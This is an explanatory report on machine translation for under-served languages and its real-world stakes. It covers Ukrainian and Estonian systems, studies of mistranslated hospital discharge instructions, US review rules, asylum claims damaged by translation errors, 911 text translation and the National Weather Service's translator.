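By the summer of 2022, more than 300,000 Ukrainian refugees had registered in the Czech Republic. Czech and Ukrainian are related but use different alphabets, and the available translation tools generally translated into English first. Charles University in Prague built a direct translator that spring, with organisations and companies donating text. It later added an Android app that accepts speech and can show Ukrainian in Latin letters or Czech in Cyrillic.

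Translating directly from Ukrainian to Czech preserves information that English doesn't express. A woman who says "I came" in Ukrainian uses the verb form *pryishla*, which marks her as female. Czech also has separate forms, *přišla* for a woman and *přišel* for a man. If the system first produces the English "I came", the gender is lost, and it has to guess which Czech form to use. The same happens with the polite and familiar words for "you", which Ukrainian and Czech distinguish but English does not.

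Far less parallel text existed for Czech–Ukrainian than for English–Ukrainian, so the Prague team relied heavily on back-translation. This was practical because both languages have plenty of ordinary text on the web, and their similarity also helped. The same approach would be harder for Czech and Dinka, because Dinka has little text on the web and is not similar to Czech.

WMT, the main yearly evaluation of machine translation, also added Ukrainian to its shared tasks in 2022. In these tasks, research teams and companies translate the same unseen texts, and the organisers compare the results, partly with human raters. The first round paired Ukrainian with Czech and with English, and included texts that people had typed into the Prague translator, which are much closer to refugees' needs than encyclopedia sentences. Later rounds kept Czech-to-Ukrainian translation but dropped Ukrainian-to-Czech,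 which refugees need to write to a Czech landlord or school.

The European Commission added Ukrainian to eTranslation in 2022, although Ukraine is not an EU member. A service built for the EU's official languages could therefore add another language quickly when governments wanted it.

### Live Estonian speech in Ukrainian

*Simultaneous Speech-to-Text Translation Web Application for Estonian* (Podziubanchuk, Olev and colleagues, 2026) describes a public system that translates live Estonian speech into English, Russian or Ukrainian text. The Estonian state funded it through its language technology programme. One goal was to build a practical, accurate tool for settings such as conferences and seminars. The developers are also concerned that Estonian could gradually fall out of use in higher education and technology, where English is spreading because many newcomers are reluctant to learn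 Estonian. They do not present the system as a response to the war in Ukraine.

The system is a cascade of a speech recogniser and a language model. The speaker's browser sends sound to the recogniser, which transcribes it continuously. Once enough words have arrived, the system sends five of them to the language model, along with the ten previous pieces and their translations. The model can translate all five words or wait for more text before translating some of them. In one example, an Estonian sentence begins by saying that Ukraine's military intelligence agency made a report on Thursday. The model first produces only "On", then translates the rest after receiving the next group of words.

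The system does not correct a piece of text once it has been translated, even if the recogniser later revises a word, so the captions are stable but some mistakes are permanent. The audience can scan a QR code and read along on their phones.

Podziubanchuk and colleagues trained the recogniser on about 1,334 hours of Estonian transcribed by people and roughly 4,000 hours of television transcribed by a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Estonian. They added 500 hours of English because Estonian speakers often use English terms. For translation, they adapted a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Tencent. They trained it on machine-translated sentences, so the project had to pay for very little new parallel text.

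The developers tested the system on four hours of Estonian news, press conferences and talk shows. It got 10.2% of words wrong, while a version of Whisper that processed finished recordings got 10.0% wrong. The translation followed the speaker by three to six seconds. The developers put the delay for human interpreters at three to ten seconds. The table shows BLEU scores.

| System | Estonian to English | Estonian to Russian |
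|---|---|---|
| New live system | 26.1 | 22.3 |
| Cascade on finished recordings | 31.9 | 26.6 |
| Microsoft Azure, live with revisions | 31.4 | 17.4 |
| SeamlessStreaming, live | 13.8 | 9.5 |

When working live, the new system scores four to six points lower than the cascade that has the whole recording. It is much better than SeamlessStreaming but not much better than Azure's English, although its developers describe it as much better than existing live systems. They treat Azure separately because it keeps rewriting its captions until a segment ends.

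There is no score for Ukrainian. Russian is the best available guide, because the two languages are closely related and their training sentences came from the same collection. Ukrainian quality may be similar, or lower if Tencent's model was trained on less Ukrainian than Russian. The system already translates into Ukrainian, so its output could be scored at modest cost by producing a Ukrainian reference translation of the four test hours.

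The application also works in only one direction for Ukrainians. They can use it to follow an Estonian lecture, but not to ask a question in spoken Ukrainian.

### Which advantages mattered

| | Kannada | Greek | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | about 44 million | about 12 million | 30 to 40 million |
| State support | Indian and Karnataka governments | Greece, Cyprus and the EU | Ukraine, the EU and host countries |
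| Well-resourced close relatives | Telugu and Tamil, to some extent | none | Russian, Polish and Czech |
| Urgent outside demand | little | little | very strong since 2022 |

Institutional support seems to have mattered more than the number of speakers. Greek has the fewest speakers of the three and no closely related language to borrow data from, yet it had large amounts of professional translation long before Kannada did. Related languages made the work on Ukrainian faster, but Tulu has so far benefited little from being related to Kannada.

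Urgent need alone is not enough to get a language supported either. A war in northern Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022 displaced large numbers of Tigrinya speakers, but neither Google nor DeepL lists the language for live speech. By contrast, developers working on Ukrainian had millions of sentences to build on, and Ukrainian refugees went to countries with well-funded language laboratories.

### What a language without a state could copy

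Recording is the easiest part of these projects to repeat in another language. AI4Bharat's recording app works offline, its questions and transcription rules are public, and VAANI's pictures need no translation. A project for Tulu or Dinka could use all of these with fairly small changes.

*AfriVoices-KE* (2026) describes a speech collection in Kenya that paid speakers $16 per accepted hour, transcribers $38 per hour and reviewers $27 per hour. If these are all hours of audio, ten transcribed hours cost $810. If transcribers are paid for their working time and need five hours for each hour of speech, the cost rises to about $2,300. Travel, venues, phone data and coordinators are extra, and could easily cost more than the pay in a remote area. Still, a small charity could afford ten hours, which was enough for a usable recogniser in most of the languages in Meta's tests.

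Parallel text is harder to produce. The Kenyan project paid translators about eight cents a sentence. At that rate, the 40,000 pairs at which quality first improves would cost $3,200, and a million would cost $80,000. But a translator who completes 200 sentences a day would need about 20 working years to produce a million, not counting time for checking. The EU already had thousands of translators doing such work for other reasons, and Kannada had enough text on the web to mine. A language with neither has to rely on tens of thousands of pairs and whatever a multilingual model can transfer from related languages.

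Producing machine-made transcripts and translations, which saved a lot of work in Greek and Estonian, also requires a reasonably good existing system. The Estonian team has published its training scripts, but someone adapting them to Tulu would first need Tulu recordings with reliable transcripts.

*Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022) describes work on Gondi, which has around three million speakers in central India but is not one of India's scheduled languages. In five months, 55 volunteers and staff of a community media organisation translated 37,173 sentences, with six of them doing nearly half the work. Many wrote in Latin letters instead of the Devanagari script that the translation model needed, so fewer than 12,000 sentences were usable.

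An earlier trial had paid Gondi translators by the sentence. Quality fell because translators earned more by working fast than by working carefully, and some of the careful ones left when they saw others earn more for poor work. The researchers recommend fixed salaries unless the work is strictly checked. This makes the Kenyan rate of eight cents a sentence look like worse value. It also means a small project needs a funder who will pay the same few people for months or years.

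## Translated instructions for hospital patients

Indian officials have announced hospital uses of Bhashini without giving error rates. In the United States, researchers have measured how often machine translation gets medical text wrong and how many of the errors could harm a patient. Most of this research is on discharge instructions, the written notes patients take home about their diagnosis, their medicines and when to come back.

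More than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well", and few seem to leave hospital with instructions they can read. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received their instructions in that language.

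### Google Translate in the emergency department

*Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019) tested Google Translate on 100 sets of emergency department instructions that clinicians had typed for particular patients. The researchers deliberately included many that changed a patient's medicines. Bilingual translators translated the Spanish and Chinese output back into English, and clinicians compared the result with the original, sentence by sentence.

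Google got the content right in 92% of the 647 sentences when translating into Spanish and 81% when translating into Chinese. The clinicians judged that 2% of all the Spanish sentences and 8% of all the Chinese ones could cause significant harm. Each set of instructions averaged six or seven sentences, so if these errors were spread at random, about 14% of the Spanish sets and 41% of the Chinese ones would contain at least one.

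One instruction told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine", meaning to stop taking it for now, until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. The Chinese version told the patient to "keep taking kidney medicine". Doctors usually pause a drug because it is doing damage or building up in the body, and the clinicians rated this error as potentially life-threatening.

Some errors came from the original English. One clinician had typed "low back stain" instead of "strain", and both translations told the patient about a mark on their back. In both languages, sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes had 2.6 times the odds of a wrong translation. Informal English also caused errors, such as "if you pass out" becoming "if you pass" in Chinese. A clinician who knows no Chinese can still prevent some errors by proofreading and writing plainly.

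*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) tested translations of 20 common phrases into seven languages. Twenty native speakers who did not work in health care each read the translations and explained in English what they meant. The table shows how often the translations kept the original meaning.

| Language | Meaning preserved |
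|---|---|
| Spanish | 94% |
| Tagalog | 90% |
| Korean | 82.5% |
| Chinese | 81.7% |
| Vietnamese | 77.5% |
| Farsi | 67.5% |
| Armenian | 55% |

There were only two Armenian raters, so the true figure for Armenian could be from 38% to 71%. The raters had lived in the United States for 23 years on average and knew English well, so newly arrived patients might have understood less.

Machine translation into Armenian changed over-the-counter ibuprofen to "anti-tank missile". In Chinese, the blood thinner Coumadin became "soybean", so a patient whose Coumadin level was too high would have read that they should stop taking soybean. The Chinese error is probably more dangerous because patients would recognize the Armenian one as a mistake, but could easily give up soy and keep taking a drug that can cause fatal bleeding.

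Taira and colleagues rated severity on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is safest, and the averages ranged from 4.8 for Spanish to 3.4 for Armenian. They did not report what share of the errors could cause harm.

### Language models and human translators

Human translators make mistakes too, and neither of these studies measured how many. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's Azure AI Translator with professionals on 34 sets of instructions from Seattle Children's Hospital, divided into 148 sections. Other professional translators scored both versions without knowing which was which, and counted an error as clinically important if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

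| Language | Sections with an important error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole sets with an important error: machine | Whole sets: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

Even the professional translators failed this strict standard in a fifth of the Chinese sections, so comparing the machine with them is more informative than looking at the machine's error rate alone. In Spanish, the two did not differ by section, and the difference for whole sets of instructions could be due to chance. In Somali, the machine made important errors in seven times as many sections as the professionals did.

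In one of the study's examples, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". In another, an instruction for parents to check that a feeding tube was in the right place before each feeding became an instruction to check the "test tube". The feeding tube carries food through the nose to the stomach, and food can enter the lungs if the tube is in the wrong place.

The hospital had tried to improve the translator by supplying its own professionally translated leaflets, 1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Staff compared the original and adapted translations of two sets of instructions in each of these languages and preferred the adapted version only in Vietnamese. Microsoft had not enabled adaptation for Somali, which needed the most help.

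Seattle's informatics staff chose a dedicated translator partly because they feared that a language model would make things up. *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) tested one such model, ChatGPT-4o, on 20 short texts from another children's hospital. It compared the model's translations with those of professionals, and with ChatGPT translations that professionals had edited. The 42 raters, who were linguists, clinicians and family caregivers, did not know the source of each version.

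ChatGPT did as well as professional translators in Bengali, scoring 3.6 out of 5 for overall quality compared with their 3.5. In Armenian, it scored 2.4, while the professionals scored 3.6. Editing raised ChatGPT's Armenian score to 3.9, slightly above the professionals' score.

The table shows how often raters preferred the unedited ChatGPT version to the other two and how long the human work took per text. Unedited ChatGPT was the least popular choice in every language except Spanish, for which the paper gives no separate preference figure.

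| Language | Preferred unedited ChatGPT | Minutes to edit | Minutes to translate from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | – | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Bengali | 22.1% | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Arabic | 17.1% | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Somali | 14.2% | 3.9 | 21.0 |
| Chinese | 13.6% | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Armenian | 5.0% | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Editing saved almost no time in Armenian, presumably because so much needed fixing. Raters also scored ChatGPT's Somali poorly, yet the editors spent under four minutes on each text, and the edited versions still scored below the professional translations for completeness and fluency. The editors may have accepted sentences they would not have written themselves. If so, a hospital can't assume a translation is safe just because a qualified person has looked at it.

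Wu and colleagues compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on translations of four sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The only significant difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT averaged 3.75 out of 5 and Google 3.19. The reviewers found potentially harmful errors from Google and Copilot in Albanian and Portuguese, but none from ChatGPT in any language. This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because ChatGPT produced only 12 translations. A tool with a 20% chance of making a harmful error in each translation would still produce 12 without one about 7% of the time.

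The reviewers also found no harmful errors in the Vietnamese translations from any of the three tools, whereas Martos and colleagues found important errors in 41% of the Vietnamese sections. The studies used different tools, texts and scoring, so their harm rates are not directly comparable.

### Where the gap remains

Spanish has ranked near the top in every study that included it. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Spanish-speaking doctors and medical interpreters judged Claude Sonnet's translations of 100 sets of instructions to be accurate.

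Some other languages have at least partly caught up. In *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation*, Kong, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each got at least 90% of Chinese sentences right. They put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. Google Translate got 81% right in the 2019 study, which two of the same researchers had worked on. The two studies may have used different texts, but the improvement is probably real.

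The gap is still wide for Armenian and Somali. Armenian came last in the study by Taira and colleagues, and four years later Armenian and Somali were the two languages ChatGPT translated worst.

Brewster and Wu tested versions of ChatGPT from 2024. Newer models may well do better, but machine translation does not always improve over time. In the pandemic test by Bansal and colleagues, Microsoft's translations into Somali scored lower in 2026 than in 2025.

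None of these studies included Greek, Kannada or Ukrainian. The closest evidence for Ukrainian comes from Russian, in which both tools that Kong and colleagues tested did worse than in Spanish and Chinese. Since Russian has more training data than Ukrainian, a hospital with Ukrainian patients should not expect results as good as those for Spanish.

### What a patient would get instead

Taira and colleagues point out that most US hospitals can reach an interpreter by telephone, but many have no quick way to get a written translation. They recommend giving the patient the English instructions and having an interpreter translate them aloud. The patient then repeats the main points in their own words so that the clinician can catch misunderstandings. This is much safer than an unchecked machine translation, but a patient who forgets the dose at home has only the English page and has to find someone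 to read it to them.

A written professional translation solves that problem if it arrives in time. According to Martos and colleagues, hospitals can get one in 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional cases, but it more commonly takes several days. Translating takes up little of that time. Professionals in Brewster's study needed about 17 minutes for an average text of 75 words, and at that pace the median Seattle set of 243 words would take about 55 minutes. Editing a machine translation instead would take roughly 23 minutes. That saves money, but the patient gets the instructions only slightly sooner if the request waits in a queue for two days.

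Hospitals could shorten the queue by translating more in advance. In the Seattle sample, 27 of the 34 sets consisted entirely of standard template text. A professional could translate each template once, and staff would then need a new translation only for details such as "come to the eye clinic at eight on Thursday".

Asking a relative to translate is often the quickest option. But a patient's son may not know the medical words in either language, and the patient may not want to discuss a pregnancy or a drug problem in front of him. Many patients get neither a relative's help nor a translation, and go home with instructions they can't read.

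### The case for an imperfect translation

Khoong told Medical Xpress (2019) that Google Translate was "definitely more useful than not providing anything at all". This is hard to dispute for Spanish, because a patient given instructions with 92% of the sentences translated correctly is usually better off than one who can read none of them, especially if the instructions include when to return to the emergency department.

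Even the kidney error looks less serious when compared with having no readable instructions, because a patient without them might also have kept taking the medicine out of habit. The mistranslation does the most harm if the patient would otherwise have asked someone.

Patients given a page in English know that they can't read it, so they may take it to a daughter or a pharmacist. An obvious mistranslation such as "anti-tank missile" at least alerts the reader that something has gone wrong. But a patient given a page of readable Chinese has no reason to ask for help, and the doctor who printed it can't read Chinese, so neither of them notices when one sentence means the opposite of what the doctor intended.

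The Somali translations in Seattle scored only 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so many readers would probably have realised that the text was unreliable, though not which sentences were wrong. If newer models improve grammar faster than accuracy, readers will no longer have poor grammar to warn them about the errors that remain.

Khoong and colleagues recommend printing the English next to the translation, adding a warning that a machine produced it, and having patients read the translation while someone explains the instructions aloud. A bilingual relative or pharmacist can then check the translation against the English. With these precautions, the case for machine translation is quite strong for Spanish, and reasonable for Chinese when nothing better is available. It remains weak for Somali as long as nine in ten sections contain an important error.

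The ratings also don't measure whether patients act correctly on what they read. Researchers quoted in Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* argue that a flawless translation can still fail if its vocabulary is too difficult for the patient. They would test whether patients can identify the safe action after reading. Brewster's English originals were written at about a tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level, so even a faithful translation would have been hard for many parents to follow.

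### Spoken consultations

Results for written instructions don't apply directly to live speech translation. Discharge instructions start as typed English, so they need no speech recognition. In a consultation, the system also has to recognise the speech of a patient who may be in pain and speaking Somali or Kannada. The best recogniser in the Indian test of clinical speech got 35% of Kannada words wrong.

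In conversation, unlike on paper, a doctor who sees a puzzled face can rephrase the question, and a patient can ask for something to be repeated. This helps only with errors that sound wrong, so an instruction mistranslated as "Keep taking the medicine" would cause no more confusion in speech than in writing.

Testing translation tools in real emergencies raises practical and ethical problems. *Evaluating the Usefulness of Translation Technologies for Emergency Response Communication* (2019) therefore used acted scenarios written by a paediatrician and an emergency doctor. Potential users played the parts and judged the tools, which included Google Translate. A wrong instruction won't harm an actor, but actors may be calmer and easier to understand than real patients.

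### The US rule on human review

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the main US health insurance law, bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, including discrimination based on national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set the present language rules in HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). Hospitals may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if any of these conditions applies, according to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*:

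- the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Machine-translated discharge instructions that include a drug dose almost certainly require review. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026), a lawyer's analysis, says many other health care documents probably do too. HHS rejected a request to make review compulsory for every machine translation, so some low-risk messages, such as appointment reminders, may not need it.

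In a December 2024 letter that Nguyen describes, HHS added a narrow exception. In an emergency, staff may use an unchecked machine translation, but a translator must review it "as soon as practicable". HHS also said that patients should be warned about possible errors.

For conversations, the hospital must offer a free qualified interpreter, although the patient can decline. Nguyen notes that a qualified interpreter must show proficiency in both languages and follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The rules do not clearly include or exclude AI, but a live translation app could hardly meet that definition, and nobody can review its output before the patient hears it.

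The rules also limit the use of relatives as interpreters. A hospital can rely on a child only temporarily, in an emergency that threatens someone's safety or welfare, when no qualified interpreter is immediately available. It can rely on an adult relative in a similar emergency. It can also do so if the patient asks for this in private with a qualified interpreter present, provided that the relative agrees and the arrangement is appropriate.

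The requirement to have machine translations reviewed was in force on 20 July 2026 and very probably still is in December. A federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but HHS (2026) explained in June that the ruling concerned gender identity. In July, HHS (2026) ended liability for "disparate impact" under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, a separate law. Disparate impact means that a policy unintentionally puts one group at a disadvantage, as an English-only discharge policy might. Patients have probably lost one way to challenge such a policy, but the review requirement comes from Section 1557.

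Hospitals have had less help applying the rule. A September 2025 paper, quoted in Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare*, found no detailed guidance from the federal government or professional bodies on how to use language models for translation. Some states are adding their own rules. A California bill, pending in the state Senate in May 2026, would state explicitly that AI without human review does not count as a qualified interpreter or translator.

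## Machine translation in asylum cases and emergency warnings

Hospital patients in the United States can ask for a qualified interpreter. People applying for asylum from a detention centre, or texting an emergency line while hiding from an intruder, usually have to accept whatever translation is available and may never learn that a machine produced it.

### A pronoun in an asylum application

The best-known asylum case involves a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. According to Rest of World's *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), a US court denied her claim because her written application did not match her interviews. She had described going through one event alone, but the written statement seemed to include other people. Uma Mirkhail, a translator who specialises in Afghan languages, reviewed the documents in 2020 and found that an automated tool had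 changed "I" to "we".

The difference between "I" and "we" can be tiny in the original. In Dari, Afghanistan's other main language, the written forms of *raftam* ("I went") and *raftim* ("we went") differ by a single letter.

Such a small error can matter because many asylum seekers have no documents or witnesses, so the decision depends largely on whether officials believe them. Officials compare the applicant's written account with the spoken one, and since 2005, US law has allowed them to count any inconsistency against the applicant, even one that is not central to the claim. Translation errors can create such inconsistencies, and even a tool that gets 99% of sentences right will probably make at least one error in a statement of 100 sentences.

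Spanish speakers have had similar trouble, although Spanish is among the best-served languages. Futurism, retelling a report in *The Guardian*, describes a woman whose claim failed after a tool translated *mi jefe*, her term for her abuser, as "boss". The phrase literally means "my boss", but she was using it colloquially to mean "my father".

In another case, reported in The Star's *AI's 'insane' translation mistakes endanger US asylum cases* (2023), the translation app kept breaking down while lawyers were using it to talk to a woman about domestic abuse. The lawyers ran out of time and missed a crucial detail.

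### Why there is no error rate

These cases show that a mistranslation can damage a claim, but not how often this happens. The number of separate cases is also unclear. A translator interviewed by PBS described the same change from "I" to "we", but said the language was Dari. According to the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms involving AI, a government agency denied the Pashto speaker's claim, but Rest of World reported that a court did. The accounts could describe two cases or one case retold with mistakes.

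Much of the evidence comes from one organisation, Respond Crisis Translation, whose translators have worked on more than 13,000 asylum applications. They are well placed to notice errors, but they are not neutral. In *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, the group complains that translators are losing their jobs to machine translation.

The only percentage being quoted is weak evidence. A translator with the group estimated that machine translation had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. People may be more likely to call in a crisis translator when something has already gone wrong, so his cases are probably worse than average. "Problems" could also mean anything from a misspelt name to a lost asylum claim.

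Many errors may go unreported, because an applicant who can't read English can't find the mistakes in their own application. Mirkhail found the wrong pronoun only because she could read both versions. To measure how errors affect decisions, an agency would have to record the applicant's language, the translation tool and the outcome together. Few agencies do this, so the effect is mostly unmeasured.

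The tools have changed since these reports. Google Translate did not offer Dari in 2023. By 2026, its app translated Dari in both directions, according to Bansal and colleagues, although Google's service for developers could only translate from Dari. In their pandemic test, Microsoft's score for translating Dari into English rose from 57.4 to 63.1 chrF++ between 2023 and 2026. But a translated asylum statement could easily score that high even if every "I" had been changed to "we".

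### Which tools agencies use, and under what rules

Both applicants and the government can use machine translation in an asylum case. Applicants must complete the US asylum form entirely in English. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, objects that this applies even in detention centres that provide no translator. In 2023, immigration officials were using Google Translate. Customs and Border Protection had its own app, CBP Translate, built on Google's cloud service, and the Department of Homeland Security had contracts with two large translation companies, Lionbridge and TransPerfect.

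US regulations require a certified English translation of any foreign-language document that an applicant files. The translator must sign a statement that the translation is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate it. A signer who reads both texts carefully should catch a bad machine translation, but the signature doesn't prove that they read them.

Federal policy has since moved towards less human translation. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 directing agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their programmes, Smart Cities Dive reports. In a memo that July, the Justice Department told agencies to cut "non-essential" multilingual services and to use AI and other technology to translate more cheaply, according to Nextgov's *National Weather Service's AI translation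 project lacks long-term plan, watchdog says* (2026). US hospitals, by contrast, must have a qualified person review a machine translation when accuracy is essential.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts strict duties on AI systems that help authorities examine asylum applications. However, its preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task that may be exempt because it has little influence on the decision. The Afghan case is a good argument against that reasoning, because the translation created the inconsistency that the court relied on.

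### Ukrainians and Afghans in the same countries

Most Ukrainians in the EU have never had to go through this process, because in March 2022 EU governments gave people fleeing the Russian invasion temporary protection as a group, without individual asylum interviews. Afghan and Eritrean asylum seekers normally have to convince an official that their account is true, so their legal status is much more likely to depend on how a pronoun is translated.

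Displaced Ukrainians mainly need translation for everyday business, such as a message to a landlord, a form from a school or a conversation at a clinic. The texts that people typed into Charles University's Czech–Ukrainian translator show directly what its users wanted to say, but not whether the landlord understood or how often a user gave up and asked a Russian-speaking neighbour. An app that translates in only one direction, as the Estonian lecture service does, can also fail these users.

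Speakers of Pashto or Tigrinya have more at stake and worse tools. In Rahman's Pashto test, the speech recogniser performed poorly even when people read prepared sentences, and a frightened person describing an arrest would be harder to transcribe.

### How US emergency managers use translation

People also cannot choose their translator in an emergency. Unlike in asylum cases, the translation is usually from English, because officials write in English for residents who may not read it.

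Bansal and colleagues cite two 2026 studies as showing that US emergency managers use machine translation. Jen Wilson and two members of Bansal's team wrote the first, a workshop paper on translated alerts and warnings that draws on Wilson's work with emergency managers across the country. The second is an independent study by Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026), *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*. They interviewed 32 emergency managers from different parts of the United States about how they use AI and how they would like to use it, then sorted the answers into 136 specific uses in seven categories.

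Interviews with 32 people can show that a practice exists and why people adopt it, but not what share of the country's emergency managers translate alerts by machine. Foubert and colleagues also asked about AI in general, with translation as one possible use. Their findings on money and staff explain much of machine translation's appeal. Emergency managers have too few staff and shrinking budgets. Commercial products tend to be very expensive and do only one narrow job, while a free translation website is available immediately.

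A survey commissioned by Colorado's legislature in 2023 found similar limits. *Inclusive Emergency Alerts for Colorado* (MacPherson-Krutsky, Painter and Villarreal, 2024) reports 222 responses from people who work in emergency response. Authorities in the state often lack the funding, staff, training and guidance to reach people who speak other languages or have disabilities, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2026). The researchers now plan focus groups with residents, which should show how people understand the alerts.

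Machine translation may well be good enough for some of this work. Robinson (2025) tested it for natural disasters in languages spoken by communities at risk from tropical cyclones, including low-resource languages, and found the commercial systems promising. People who build tools for warnings still seem reluctant to leave the wording to a machine. *CrisiLangs* (2026) is a collection for training models to write warnings in Greek, Italian, Bulgarian and German. Its developers used machine translation for event descriptions and official guidelines, but had native speakers translate and adapt the warnings.

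### Texting 911 in Arabic and Nepali

Officials in central Ohio bought automatic translation for a 911 centre without a way to test it. The centre accepts text messages, and in 2025 it began offering translation in 55 languages. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit that September by two of its authors and colleagues who spoke Arabic and Nepali. They brought phrases from real text messages, with typos, slang and dialect.

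Both colleagues had trouble with the system. For Arabic, it was designed to handle only Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers come from the Bhutanese-Nepali community and text almost entirely in Latin letters. The Nepali-speaking colleague was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the characters he needed.

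Standard tests would not have revealed this. The software's supplier advertises that it uses Microsoft's translation service, which scored 72.0 chrF++ from Nepali into English in the pandemic test, far above the minimum for a usable translation. But the test sentences were carefully written and in Devanagari. A buyer who saw only that score could reasonably have concluded that the software could handle Nepali.

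The supplier had given the centre's staff no evaluation data, and nobody was measuring whether the tool met its stated goal of faster responses. No human translator checked the messages, either at the time or afterwards. The dispatcher saw both the original and the translation, but normally couldn't read the original. Nothing showed the person texting that a machine was translating, or which language it had detected, so they had no reason to switch to simpler words.

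Texting is meant for people who are deaf or hard of hearing, or who can't speak safely. Dispatchers ask anyone who texts whether they can safely call instead, and voice calls come with human interpreters. But one local news report said residents could text in their own language "instead of relying on language interpreters". Anyone who acted on this would have given up a human interpreter for a tool that might not recognise their writing.

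No press coverage listed the 55 supported languages, so Court and colleagues had to get the list from the centre. Some of the county's most common languages were missing from it, and messages in non-Latin scripts got through only on AT&T's mobile network.

The interpreters seem underused. About 6.4% of the area's residents aged over five speak English less than "very well", but the centre used interpreters in only about 4,000 of its 670,000 calls in 2024, or 0.6%. Many of these residents probably manage in English or have a relative call for them. Others may not call at all. The figures don't show how much each explanation contributes to the gap.

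Court and colleagues want the service to tell users that a machine is translating. They accept that a long notice could slow or confuse someone in danger, and that researchers should test this. One short line in the user's language, asking for simple sentences, would be a reasonable start.

### How the National Weather Service built its translator

The US National Weather Service prepared much more carefully. Its bilingual forecasters had translated forecasts by hand for years, often on top of their normal duties. In 2021 the agency began looking for an automatic system, and chose one from LILT, a translation company. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two organisations adapted it.

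The project began with hurricane bulletins in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the office had decades of Spanish translations. The model drafted a translation, a forecaster corrected it, and the system learned from each correction. When a sentence came up again, the system reused the approved version. Translating a public advisory on a tropical cyclone had taken a forecaster 45 minutes to an hour, but by 2023 it took five to seven minutes.

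The agency's models start from LILT's general translator and then train on only 60,000 to 80,000 words of weather text per language. That is enough only because the general translator already works passably. Weather bulletins are unusually suitable for this method because they are very repetitive.

The team also had to choose words that people from different countries would understand. San Juan's forecasters called a thunderstorm a *tronada*, a word the agency's Cuban and Mexican staff did not recognise. The national model uses *tormenta eléctrica* instead.

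### How the agency checks the translations

The University of Illinois quotes Trujillo-Falcón as giving accuracy scores above 95%. The figure comes from a LILT measure of how closely the model's word predictions match a human translator's edits. Because the measure requires a human translator, LILT does not calculate it for the automatic translations that the agency uses for urgent warnings and for offices without bilingual staff.

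For those, the agency developed another check. A separate model translates the Spanish or French back into English, and software compares the result with the original. This lets a forecaster who knows no Spanish look for errors, but translating back into English can introduce new ones.

Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues illustrate the check with the title "Tropical Weather Outlook". The machine's Spanish version was identical to the human one, but it translated back as "Perspective on Weather Conditions in the Tropics" and scored 0.72 on COMET. The French version used the word for "forecast" where the human translator had preferred "overview". It translated back as "Tropical weather forecast" and scored 0.94, higher than the Spanish version that matched the human translation exactly. The researchers chose this example to show how the scores behave, and one short title is not evidence of the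 system's overall quality. Still, it is a good reason not to rely on such scores without a bilingual reader.

The public can also rate each translation with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and human reviewers correct those rated down. These ratings will catch clumsy or incomprehensible text more easily than a fluent warning with the wrong day.

### The 2025 interruption and the service since

The agency's contract with LILT expired in March 2025 and the translations stopped. The Associated Press reported the pause in early April, and *National Weather Service no longer translating products* (O'Malley, 2025) includes the agency's confirmation that the contract had lapsed. On 24 April the agency's parent body announced that it had reinstated the contract and expected translations to resume by 28 April, according to Eos (2025). The lapsed contract, not a technical failure, left people who relied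 on the translations without them for several weeks in spring, when tornadoes are common.

The new contract is worth $600,000 a year, down from about $1 million, Nextgov reports. That is a little over two cents for each of the 26 million people in the country with limited English. The agency now has less scope to improve its models, and it could not start work on new languages before April 2026. It also requested no money for the project in the 2026 budget year because it was waiting for guidance on the order that made English the official language.

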